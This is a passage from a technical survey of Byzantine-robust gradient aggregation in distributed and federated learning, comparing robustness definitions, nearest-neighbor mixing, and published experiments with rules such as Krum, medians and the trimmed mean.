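For ten workers, two of them attackers, the factor 8f/(n − f) is 2, so the theorem turns any κ into 2(κ + 1). Krum's published coefficient rises from 7.77 to 17.5. With one attacker among ten, only a rule with κ above 8 would benefit, and none of the rules considered here has a κ that large.

With 100 workers and five attackers, mixing improves the published coefficient for Krum from 6.15 to 3.01 and for both medians from 4.46 to 2.30, but worsens the coefficient for the trimmed mean from 0.35 to 0.57. Allouah and colleagues acknowledge that the trimmed mean is order-optimal without mixing.

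Its deterioration is not an artifact of a loose proof. Return to the input with n − 2f honest workers at 0, f at 1 and the attackers just above −1. The honest workers at 0 and the attackers all have the same neighborhood, so n − f of the mixed vectors coincide at about −f/(n − f). Those n − f vectors could be the honest ones, and every robust rule must then return their common value. The squared error approaches 4f²/(n − f)², and the honest variance is f(n − 2f)/(n − f)². Dividing one by the other gives, for every rule F with a finite κ,

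$$\kappa^*(F \text{ after NNM}) \ge \frac{4f}{n-2f}=4r .$$

This limit holds for every choice of F and is four times the κ* of the trimmed mean alone. It is also the lower bound for Multi-Krum with m = n − f, and the proof of that bound uses the mirror image of the same input. With ten workers and two attackers, the limit is 4/3. The coordinate-wise median alone has a κ* of 1, so mixing worsens its worst case too.

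The upper bound can also be sharper when attackers are few. The proof replaces a sum over the at most f honest vectors missing from each neighborhood by a sum over all of S. Keep the smaller sum and write $d_i$ for an honest vector's distance from $\bar{x}_S$. The distance between two honest vectors is at most $d_i + d_j$. Summed over all honest i and their missing vectors j, the $d_i^2$ add up to at most f(n − f)Σ_S and the $d_j^2$ to at most (n − f)²Σ_S. With the triangle inequality, this gives

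$$V+b^2 \le \frac{4f}{n-f}\left(1+\sqrt{\frac{f}{n-f}}\right)^2\Sigma_S .$$

As f/n goes to 0, the factor approaches half of the published 8f/(n − f). It is smaller than the published one when fewer than about 15 percent of the workers are Byzantine. The following ranges for 100 workers and five attackers use this factor, the limit 4r and the best bounds on each plain rule:

| Rule | κ, published | With NNM, published theorem | κ* | κ* with NNM |
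|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 6.15 | 3.01 | 1.11 to 2.85 | 0.22 to 1.23 |
| Geometric median | 4.46 | 2.30 | 1.11 to 4.46 | 0.22 to 1.74 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 4.46 | 2.30 | 1.07 | 0.22 to 0.66 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.35 | 0.57 | 0.06 | 0.22 to 0.34 |

In this setting, mixing certainly improves the coordinate-wise median and worsens the trimmed mean. For Krum the two ranges overlap slightly, so an improvement is likely but unproven. With two attackers among 100, Krum certainly improves, as its κ* drops from at least 1.04 to at most 0.37. Multi-Krum reaches a κ* between 0.22 and 0.23 for five attackers without mixing and with the same order of computation, so on this criterion a server that can run Multi-Krum with m = n − f has no reason to mix first.

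### The 2023 experiments

Allouah and colleagues nevertheless found large gains in practice, including for the trimmed mean. In their five-attack test with 17 workers, four of them Byzantine, they also ran each rule with bucketing and with NNM. They trained a small convolutional network on MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, and divided the images among workers using a Dirichlet distribution with parameter 0.1, which leaves many workers with only one or two kinds of digit. Each run took 800 steps with batches of 25 images and worker momentum of 0.9, and they repeated it with five random seeds.

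The attackers used five strategies:

- "A Little is Enough" sends the honest average plus a multiple of the standard deviation in each entry.
- "Fall of Empires" sends the honest average multiplied by a factor, which may be negative.
- Sign flipping sends the negative of the honest average.
- Label flipping computes gradients on images whose label l has become 9 − l.
- Mimic copies one honest worker.

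For A Little is Enough and Fall of Empires, the attackers searched every round for the multiplier that pushed the server's output farthest from the honest average. Both attacks are therefore tuned to the defense in use, although each searches along a single direction.

The table gives each method's accuracy under whichever of the five attacks hurt it most. Training without attackers reached 98.0 percent.

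| Rule | Plain | With bucketing | With NNM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10.19% | 36.10% | 70.07% |
| Geometric median | 57.86% | 39.83% | 75.27% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 19.48% | 42.80% | 75.20% |
| Trimmed mean | 27.45% | 42.80% | 79.04% |

NNM raises the worst-case accuracy of every rule and brings the four rules within nine points of one another. For Krum, the coordinate-wise median and the trimmed mean, it also has the best accuracy under each attack. This is not true for the geometric median, which reaches 92.0 percent under A Little is Enough without mixing but 81.3 percent with NNM, and which does better with bucketing than with NNM under sign flipping, label flipping and mimic. NNM gives the geometric median its best worst-case accuracy only because the alternatives do worse under other attacks. With bucketing, accuracy falls below 45 percent under Fall of Empires and A Little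 is Enough, and the plain version reaches only 66 percent under Fall of Empires and 58 percent under sign flipping.

Two entries in the bucketing column are identical because bucketing turns the trimmed mean into the median. With four attackers among 17, the bucket size is 2, so the server gets nine averages, of which four may be contaminated. Trimming four values at each end leaves only the median. The trimmed mean also loses its main strength, a low κ*, which rises ninefold from 0.44 to 4, while buckets of two only halve the expected squared spread. As a result, bucketing lowered the trimmed mean's accuracy from 76.2 to 55.9 percent under A Little is Enough and from 70.0 to 42.8 percent under Fall of Empires, although it helped under the other three attacks. With six or eight attackers among 17, the bucket size is 1 and bucketing has no effect.

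These accuracies need some caution because each is the highest value a run reached at any of its 800 steps, so a run that climbed to 80 percent and then collapsed would still count as 80. The spread across seeds is wide, at about 21 points for the median with bucketing and about nine for the median with NNM. All runs also clipped long gradients, which Allouah and colleagues note may have helped the robust rules. They were also testing their own method against attacks they chose.

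The experiments on CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs in ten classes, used 17 workers, two of them attackers, and ran for 2,000 steps. Under the A Little is Enough attack with moderately different data (Dirichlet parameter 1), the geometric median and the coordinate-wise median with bucketing ended near 10 percent accuracy, which is chance level. With nearly uniform data (parameter 10), the coordinate-wise median with bucketing stayed at 10 percent and the geometric median barely reached 30. Krum with bucketing did better, but its accuracy was lower and more variable than that of any rule with NNM. Label flipping was a much weaker attack. Every method learned under it, and with nearly uniform data the rules with NNM did about as well as training without attackers. The other three attacks had effects similar to label flipping.

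In every round of the CIFAR-10 runs, they also measured the aggregate's error directly, dividing its distance from the honest average by the honest standard deviation. Under both A Little is Enough and Fall of Empires, this ratio was lower for NNM than for bucketing throughout training, and it fluctuated less. They present it as an empirical estimate of κ, but it must be squared first because κ compares squared error with variance. Even the squared ratio reflects only the error these attacks caused, and κ* can be larger.

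### Why the gain goes beyond the theorem

The theorem covers none of these results, because with 17 workers the condition n > 9f allows only one attacker and the experiments had at least two. For four attackers, the published factor 8f/(n − f) is 2.46. The lower limit 4r is 1.78, which exceeds the κ* without mixing of both the coordinate-wise median (1.6) and the trimmed mean (0.44). Mixing therefore provably worsens the worst case of both rules in a single round, yet their worst accuracy in the experiments rose by more than 50 points.

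Allouah and colleagues suspect that an average-case analysis would explain the gain for the trimmed mean. A simple case illustrates what such an analysis might show. Suppose 13 honest workers hold such different data that they send mutually orthogonal unit vectors, and four attackers copy the first worker's vector. Plain Krum selects the vector with five copies. Its squared error equals the honest variance, 12/13, so the ratio of the two is 1. After NNM, each mixed vector averages 13 received vectors, at most five of which are copies of the same one. However the server breaks ties, each mixed vector's squared distance from the honest average is at most 20/169, so Krum's ratio is at most 0.13.

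Mixing helps here because the honest vectors differ in many directions, and averaging over a neighborhood cancels most of those differences. In the input behind the limit 4r, all the differences lie along a single line, with f honest workers on one side and the attackers on the other. Gradients from workers with different digits are probably closer to the first case, with differences in many directions.

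### Other mixing steps

The last step of the proof doesn't depend on how the server mixed the vectors. Suppose that some pre-aggregation step satisfies

$$\frac{1}{n-f}\sum_{i\in S}\|y_i-\bar{x}_S\|^2 \le \alpha\,\Sigma_S$$

for every input and every S of size n − f. Then any (f,κ)-robust rule applied afterwards has κ′ ≤ α(κ + 1). The number α is the contraction factor of the mixing step, and for NNM it is at most 8f/(n − f).

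Gaucher and colleagues generalize NNM in their 2026 paper on inexact gradients. Robust summation, which they introduced for gossip networks, gives a way to construct such steps. The server treats the received vectors as nodes of a fully connected network and lets each take one gossip step:

$$y_i = x_i - R(x_i-x_1,\dots,x_i-x_n),$$

where R is a robust summation with weights 1/(n − f) and error constant ρ. The sum that R has to approximate is $x_i-\bar{x}_S$, so its error is exactly $y_i$'s distance from the honest average. Its definition bounds the square of this error by ρf/(n − f) times the mean squared distance from $x_i$ to the honest vectors. Averaging over the honest workers gives

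$$\alpha \le \frac{2\rho f}{n-f}.$$

If R drops the f longest differences, the step is NNM. Dropping has ρ = 4, which gives back the factor 8f/(n − f).

Clipping has ρ = 2 and cuts the factor to 4f/(n − f). For each $x_i$, the server finds the 2f-th longest difference and shortens all longer ones to that length. At least f of the 2f longest differences come from honest workers. Clipping changes the honest sum by at most the total length of these honest differences minus f clipping lengths, and the attackers can add at most f clipping lengths. So the error is at most the summed length of 2f honest differences, divided by n − f. Squaring this bound gives ρ = 2.

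With clipping, the theorem guarantees an improvement if n > 5f and κ > 4f/(n − 5f). For 100 workers and five attackers, it bounds κ′ by 0.81 for Krum and 0.44 for the coordinate-wise median. In the ten-worker example, every honest vector ends up between −0.5 and 0.5 regardless of what the two attackers send, so the median's squared error is at most 0.25. After NNM, the attack at 2.99 raised it to almost 1. On the input that gives the limit 4r, clipping moves all ten vectors to 0, and the ratio of squared error to variance is 1/3, the lowest that any rule can guarantee for these n and f.

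Repeating a mixing step brings the vectors closer together but doesn't remove the bias. In the example with both attackers at +1, the two groups move under repeated NNM from −1 and +1 to 0 and 0.5, then to 0.25 and 0.375, and eventually converge to 1/3, the trimmed mean of the original values.

A server can also skip mixing if its rule is robust enough. Gaucher and colleagues propose a rule related to centered clipping and to the Huber estimator, which treats nearby vectors as the mean does and distant ones as the geometric median does. Its coefficient is 2f/(n − 3f), or 0.12 for 100 workers and five attackers, which is below the 0.22 that NNM imposes on every rule. They describe it as better than the existing robust rules and close to the lower bound. This is true of published bounds, but the trimmed mean's exact κ* is lower, at 0.06. Their comparison table also lists larger coefficients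 for Krum and the trimmed mean than the 2023 paper proves, which exaggerates the new rule's advantage.

Bolatov and colleagues offer NNM as an optional step before aggregation in their method with normalized updates. Under their unsquared definition, mixing can help little, because the geometric median's coefficient of at most 2(n − f)/(n − 2f) is already within a factor of 4 of the lower limit for any rule. The factor f/(n − f) in the NNM theorem comes from squaring, because the square of a sum of f distances is at most f times the sum of their squares. Without squares, this gain disappears when a few honest outliers account for most of the spread.

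Their 2026 experiments include one on MNIST with 20 workers, three of them Byzantine. The images are sorted by digit before the split, so each worker sees very few different digits. They compare three optimizers: momentum with a constant step size, momentum with a decaying step size, and their normalized method. This comparison measures the effect of normalization but doesn't isolate the effect of mixing. The published NNM theorem also can't certify an improvement here, because it requires n > 9f and the experiment has n = 20 and f = 3.

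## What the four definitions share and where their verdicts differ

All four definitions limit how far attackers can move a rule's output, but they compare the error with different measures of disagreement among honest workers. (f,κ)-robustness implies the other three because the variance among honest workers is never larger than the measures of spread those three use. Conversions in the opposite direction either lose a factor that grows with the number of workers or don't exist.

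### From κ to λ and c

As shown earlier, the average squared distance between two different honest vectors is 2(n − f)/(n − f − 1) times the honest variance. That average is at most D², where D is the honest diameter. Therefore

$$\Sigma_S \le \frac{n-f-1}{2(n-f)}\,D^2 \le \frac{D^2}{2}.$$

Multiplying by κ and taking the square root gives the conversion λ = √(κ/2). Allouah and colleagues point out that this conversion improves the older coefficient of the coordinate-wise median, which grew with the number of workers or entries.

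For ten workers and two attackers, the trimmed mean has κ* = 1/3, so the sharper of the two bounds on Σ_S gives λ ≤ √(7/48), or about 0.38. The earlier example with 28 entries has exactly this ratio of error to diameter, so √(7/48) is the trimmed mean's smallest possible λ for vectors with at least 28 entries. The 2022 proof gave 1.41. For the coordinate-wise median, κ* = 1 gives λ ≤ 0.66 in place of 3.54.

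The conversion to c uses the same identity. The (f,κ) bound holds for every list of vectors, so it also holds on average over random ones, whatever the attackers do in response. If ρ² bounds the expected squared distance between any two honest vectors, then

$$\mathbb{E}\|F-\bar{x}_S\|^2 \le \kappa\,\mathbb{E}\,\Sigma_S \le \frac{\kappa}{2}\rho^2 = c\,\delta\rho^2 \quad\text{with}\quad c=\frac{\kappa n}{2f}.$$

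For the trimmed mean, c is n/(2(n − 2f)), which with two attackers falls from 0.83 for ten workers to 0.52 for 100. For the coordinate-wise median, κ* is 1 in both settings, so c rises from 2.5 to 25.

### What the way back costs

The factor n − f in the conversion from λ back to κ comes from bounding the diameter by the variance. The squared distance between honest vectors i and j is at most $2(d_i^2+d_j^2)$, and the squared deviations of all honest vectors add up to (n − f)Σ_S. So D² is at most 2(n − f)Σ_S, and an (f,λ)-resilient averaging rule is (f,κ)-robust with

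$$\kappa \le 2\lambda^2(n-f).$$

The bound on D² is exact if two honest vectors lie on opposite sides of the average and all the others lie on it.

Minimum-diameter averaging shows that the loss isn't just an artifact of the proof. Take ten workers, two of them attackers. Six honest workers send 0, one sends a tiny positive number and one sends 1, while both attackers send a value slightly above −1. The set of eight vectors with the smallest diameter consists of the six zeros and both attackers. Its average is about −1/4, whereas the honest average is about 1/8. The error is 3/8 of the diameter, well within the proven λ of 0.5, but the squared error is 9/7 times the variance. For general n and f, the same arrangement gives

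$$\kappa^* \ge \frac{(f+1)^2}{n-f-1}.$$

The two criteria can therefore rank rules in opposite orders. With 100 workers and two attackers, minimum-diameter averaging has the better λ, at most 0.04 compared with 0.10 for the trimmed mean on long vectors. The trimmed mean has the better κ*, 0.021 compared with at least 0.093 for minimum-diameter averaging. With 20 attackers, minimum-diameter averaging has a κ* of at least 5.6, which is worse than even the coordinate-wise median's 1.58.

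The cost of converting c to κ depends on how the (δ,c) definition measures spread. For fixed inputs and a deterministic rule, ρ² is simply D², and the bound on D² gives

$$\kappa \le \frac{2cf(n-f)}{n}.$$

With 100 workers and ten attackers, this is 18c. Gorbunov and colleagues' version averages over honest pairs and gives κ ≤ 2cf(n − f)/(n(n − f − 1)), or about 0.2c in the same setting. Up to small constants, their version is the (f,κ) definition with f/n written as a separate factor.

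Neither conversion covers a randomized rule such as a median after bucketing. For such a rule, c limits only the average over the shuffles.

### From κ to the angle

Bareilles and colleagues credit the 2023 paper with showing that (f,κ)-robustness implies (α,f)-Byzantine resilience. Allouah and colleagues relate their definition to earlier ones in an appendix section that proves only the conversions to λ and c, but the conversion to (α,f)-Byzantine resilience has a short proof.

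Let the honest gradients be independent copies of V with mean g, and write v for the total noise, so that v² = $\mathbb{E}\|V-g\|^2$. The expected honest average is g. A vector's expected value is never longer than the root of its mean squared length, so

$$\|\mathbb{E}F-g\| = \|\mathbb{E}(F-\bar{x}_S)\| \le \sqrt{\kappa\,\mathbb{E}\,\Sigma_S} \le \sqrt{\kappa}\,v .$$

The expected output thus lies in a ball of radius √κ·v around g. If this radius is smaller than ‖g‖, condition (i) holds with

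$$\sin\alpha \le \frac{\sqrt{\kappa}\,v}{\|g\|}.$$

Condition (ii) limits the moments of the output. The (f,κ) bound gives ‖F‖ ≤ ‖x̄_S‖ + √(κΣ_S), and both terms are at most a constant times the sum of the honest vectors' lengths. Raising that sum to the power r and using independence yields the products of moments that condition (ii) allows.

For Krum with ten workers and two attackers, κ = 7.77 requires a gradient 2.79 times as long as the noise, compared with 6 times in the 2017 proof. The sharper Krum bound of 4.89 lowers this to 2.21. The improvement grows with the number of workers because κ depends only on the Byzantine fraction. For 100 workers and 20 attackers, the 2017 constant is about 36, but √κ is still 2.79. This answers the question Blanchard and colleagues left open about a smaller factor, apart from the slightly different number of neighbors in the two versions of Krum. √κ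 is 0.58 for the trimmed mean and 1 for the coordinate-wise median.

The ball also bounds the true angle, as the first stage of the 2017 convergence proof requires. If workers hold different data, the same steps work with the average honest gradient in place of g and v² + G² in place of v².

There is no way to convert α back to κ. For example, the rule that outputs 1,000 times Krum's vector meets the (α,f) definition whenever Krum does. But if all honest workers send the same non-zero vector, the honest variance is zero and the rule's error is large, so its κ, λ and c are all infinite.

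### The definitions and their verdicts side by side

| | (α,f)-Byzantine resilience | (δ,c)-robust aggregation | (f,λ)-resilient averaging | (f,κ)-robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error bounded | Shortfall of the expected output along the true gradient | Squared distance to the honest average | Distance to the honest average | Squared distance to the honest average |
| Spread used | None; the noise enters through each rule's proof | Largest expected squared distance between two honest vectors | Honest diameter | Honest variance |
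| Worst case or expectation | Expectation over sampling | Expectation over sampling and the rule's own randomness | Worst case over all inputs | Worst case over all inputs |
| Byzantine fraction δ built in | No | Yes, as a factor | No | No |

All four must hold whatever the Byzantine workers send, so "expectation" never means an average over attacks.

The next table gives the verdict on each rule. A rule passes under (α,f) only if the gradient's norm is large enough compared with the noise. The other columns assume that the Byzantine fraction stays a fixed distance below one half as the number of workers grows.

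| Rule | (α,f) | (δ,c), same c for every n | (f,λ) | (f,κ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Krum | Passes | Fails; passes after bucketing for δ below 1/4 | Passes | Passes, but κ never falls much below 1 |
| Geometric median | Passes | Fails; passes after bucketing for δ below 1/2 | Passes | Passes, but κ never falls much below 1 |
| Coordinate-wise median | Passes | Fails; passes after bucketing for δ below 1/2 | Passes | Passes, but κ never falls much below 1 |
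| Minimum-diameter averaging | Passes | Fails | Passes, within a factor of 2 of the limit | Passes, but κ grows like f²/n |
| Multi-Krum, m = n − f | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes, with κ of order f/n |
| Trimmed mean | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes, with the smallest possible κ |

The medians pass under λ and κ because these definitions accept any finite coefficient. A median with κ near 1 passes whether two of ten workers are attackers or two of a million. Under the (δ,c) definition, the permitted error must shrink with the Byzantine fraction, and the median's error doesn't. The verdicts on the median differ only because the definitions set different limits on the same error. If we require κ to be at most a constant times f/n, the medians and Krum fail under κ as well.

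Krum fails the (δ,c) definition for the same reason. Bucketing fixes this only on average over shuffles, whereas the λ and κ inequalities must hold for every shuffle. If we replace the squared error in the κ definition with its average over shuffles, the bucketed rules reach a coefficient of order f/n, and the κ verdict matches the (δ,c) verdict.

Minimum-diameter averaging fails the (δ,c) definition because of rare outliers. Suppose each honest worker sends 1 with a tiny probability p and otherwise a value very close to 0. Then ρ² is about 2p, but the diameter is about 1 whenever any of the n − f honest workers sends 1, which happens with a probability of about (n − f)p. If the attackers respond to each such round with the attack from the ten-worker example, c must be at least about

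$$\frac{(f+1)^2\,n}{2f(n-f)}.$$

This is 2.3 with two attackers among 100 workers and 13.8 with 20, and it keeps growing with f.

### Why a smaller coefficient need not mean higher accuracy

In the 2023 MNIST test, the geometric median's worst accuracy over five attacks was about twice the trimmed mean's, even though the geometric median has the larger κ. This is partly because the data differed so much between workers that neither rule's κ could guarantee progress.

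An aggregate is certain to give a descent direction for the honest workers if its distance from the honest average is smaller than the length of that average. The κ bound guarantees this only if κΣ_S < ‖x̄_S‖². The test had 13 honest workers and four attackers. In the extreme case of orthogonal honest gradients of length 1, the squared length of their average is 1/13 and their variance is 12/13, so the condition becomes κ < 1/12. But no rule can have a κ below 4/9 with four attackers among 17 workers. With one attacker among n workers and the same kind of gradients, the condition becomes κ < 1/(n − 2), which no rule can meet because the smallest possible κ is 1/(n − 2).

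Real gradients on handwritten digits are fairly close to orthogonal when each worker holds only one or two digits. Accuracy then depends on how the attacks used affect the rule being tested, so a worst-case bound can't predict it. κ is more informative when honest workers mostly agree or attackers are rare, because the permitted error is then small compared with the gradient.

### Guessing the number of attackers

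All four definitions take f as given, but a real server has to estimate it. *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* analyzes the case where the server builds its rule for f̂ attackers but f are present.

An estimate that is too low can remove all protection. The paper proves that for every f̂ there is a rule that is robust against f̂ attackers and has no finite κ against any larger number. The trimmed mean is an example. Suppose the server in the ten-worker example trims one value at each end and both attackers send 9,999. One copy of 9,999 survives, and the output is 10,000/8 = 1,250. The attackers can make the output as large as they like.

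In the paper's analysis, the damage carries over to training with a standard federated method, in which each client takes several gradient steps on its own data before sending its model update. If f̂ < f, there are rules, attacks and cost functions for which the cost grows without limit from any starting point and with any constant step size. This happens even when the costs satisfy the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, under which a small gradient implies a nearly optimal cost.

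The harm from underestimating f depends on the rule. The medians don't use f, so an underestimate doesn't affect them. Krum tolerates an underestimate by one. An honest vector's score then need not include more than one attacker's vector, while a distant attacker's score must include at least two honest vectors and is therefore higher. An underestimate by two breaks Krum. With f̂ = 0 in the ten-worker example, every score includes all ten vectors, and the attackers can send 9,999 and 1,111. The mean of all ten values is then 1,111, so the second attacker's vector has the lowest score and Krum outputs it.

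Overestimates cause a limited loss. The paper shows that training inherits the factor f̂/(n − f − f̂) from the lower bound on κ. In its construction, f̂ honest clients have a cost with its minimum at −1, and all other clients, including the Byzantine ones, have a cost with its minimum at 0. The Byzantine clients follow the protocol. Since n − f̂ clients send identical updates, a rule built for f̂ attackers must output that common update and ignore the honest minority. If training converges, it ends at 0, where the squared length of the average honest gradient is

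$$\frac{\hat f}{n-f-\hat f}\,G^2 .$$

If a server guards against four attackers among ten workers but all ten are honest, this is 0.67G², and the whole loss comes from leaving out honest workers.

The experiments measured this loss for the trimmed mean with 16 clients, small color photographs and no attackers. When the clients' data differed strongly, accuracy fell from 65.6 percent without trimming to 53.0 percent with two values trimmed at each end and 43.4 percent with seven. When the data were nearly uniform across clients, it fell only from 80.2 to 77.9 percent.

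One comparison goes against the theory. With strongly differing data and four values trimmed at each end, accuracy was 48.5 percent without attackers and 54.6 percent with four, even though the exact κ* rises from 1/3 to 1/2. Unlike a worst-case attacker, the attackers in this experiment sent random noise, which probably took up many of the trimmed places and so let more honest values through.

The paper recommends an estimate as close to f as possible, but never below it. In federated learning, the number of attackers can also change from round to round. If ten of 100 clients are Byzantine and the server samples 20 clients at random each round, the sample includes two attackers on average, but more than two in about 32 percent of rounds. A trimmed mean designed for two attackers would be unprotected in those rounds.

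### Does robustness conflict with learning?

A more basic objection is that no aggregation rule can be both safe and useful. Raynal and Troncoso (2024), in *On the Conflict between Robustness and Learning in Collaborative Machine Learning*, study rules that accept an update if its distance from some reference point is below a threshold. They include Multi-Krum and clipping rules in this class.

The theorem assumes a participant whose distance, reference and threshold let it accept every benign update and reject every malicious one. Such a participant can also find good updates by searching for ones that pass its own test. The search may be very slow, but in principle the participant can learn the task alone and gains nothing from the others.

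A participant without this ability will accept some malicious updates. The attacker can keep each update just inside the threshold and repeat the attack every round, so the total shift grows with the number of rounds. Lowering the threshold slows both the attacker and honest learning. Raynal and Troncoso conclude that learning is impossible without leaving some room for manipulation.

The gradient descent theorem of Allouah and colleagues, published a year earlier, offers a possible reply. (f,κ)-robustness doesn't require the server to tell honest from malicious updates. Multi-Krum can include every malicious update in its average and still satisfy the inequality, which limits only the output's distance from the honest average. The theorem also covers the whole training run, so it already allows for an attack in every round.

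The shifts don't add up without limit because the honest gradients counteract them. Suppose worker i has the cost ‖θ − z_i‖²/2, so its gradient is θ − z_i, and let z̄ be the honest average of the z_i. The variance of the honest gradients is then G² at every model. After a gradient descent step of size 1, the model is within √κ·G of z̄, wherever it was before. The attackers can keep the model at that distance, but they can't move it farther over more rounds.

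The same example shows when collaboration is worthwhile. If worker i trains alone, it ends at z_i, where the squared length of the honest average gradient is ‖z_i − z̄‖². The average of this over the honest workers is G². Training with a robust rule guarantees a squared length of at most κG², so collaboration under attack provably beats training alone, on average over the honest workers, if κ is below 1. With ten workers and two attackers, the trimmed mean meets this condition, with κ* = 1/3, but Krum and both medians do not. In the ten-worker example, the median outputs 1, which is as far from the honest average as every honest worker's own value. No rule can have a κ below 1 once a third of the workers are Byzantine.

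The conflict is therefore real, but a matter of degree. The benefit of collaboration and the unavoidable harm from attackers both grow with G², but the harm has an extra factor of order f/n. If G is 0, attackers can do no lasting damage, but honest workers all have the same gradients, so collaboration only helps each one average out its sampling noise. If G is large, workers can learn more from each other, but attackers can also do more damage.

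Raynal and Troncoso also report experiments in which an attacker pushed the shared model's weights toward zero. On handwritten digits with two attackers among 20 participants, Multi-Krum failed to stop this when the data differed between participants. It accepted only 11 or 12 of the 20 updates, as if eight or nine participants were malicious. By the lower bound for overestimates, this setting implies a κ of at least 0.8, whereas a rule built for two attackers could have a κ of 0.125, so the result is weaker evidence against a correctly configured Multi-Krum.

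Their other experiments point to a weakness that the κ framework doesn't remove. In a diabetes prediction task with two malicious participants among ten, all three rules they tested produced a model that predicted "no diabetes" for every patient. Because most patients in the test set were healthy, the model's error rate was only 32 percent, the same as the best result in the study whose setup they reproduced.

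The convergence theorems limit only the length of the honest gradient, and a useless model can have a short one. In a network with all weights at zero, no signal passes from one layer to the next, so the gradient is zero for every weight. Only the output layer's bias has a nonzero gradient, and training it just fits the overall frequency of each answer. A model with a hidden malicious behavior on a few chosen inputs can also have a small average gradient.

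A server could look for such models by testing updates on its own data. Raynal and Troncoso argue that this leads to the same conflict, because the test is only as good as that data. In a trial with ten honest participants, one of them held a random tenth of the digit images and tested updates with two published rules of this kind, which accepted 32 and 37 percent of the harmful updates. Giving this participant more of the data improved its judgments but left it little to learn from the others.
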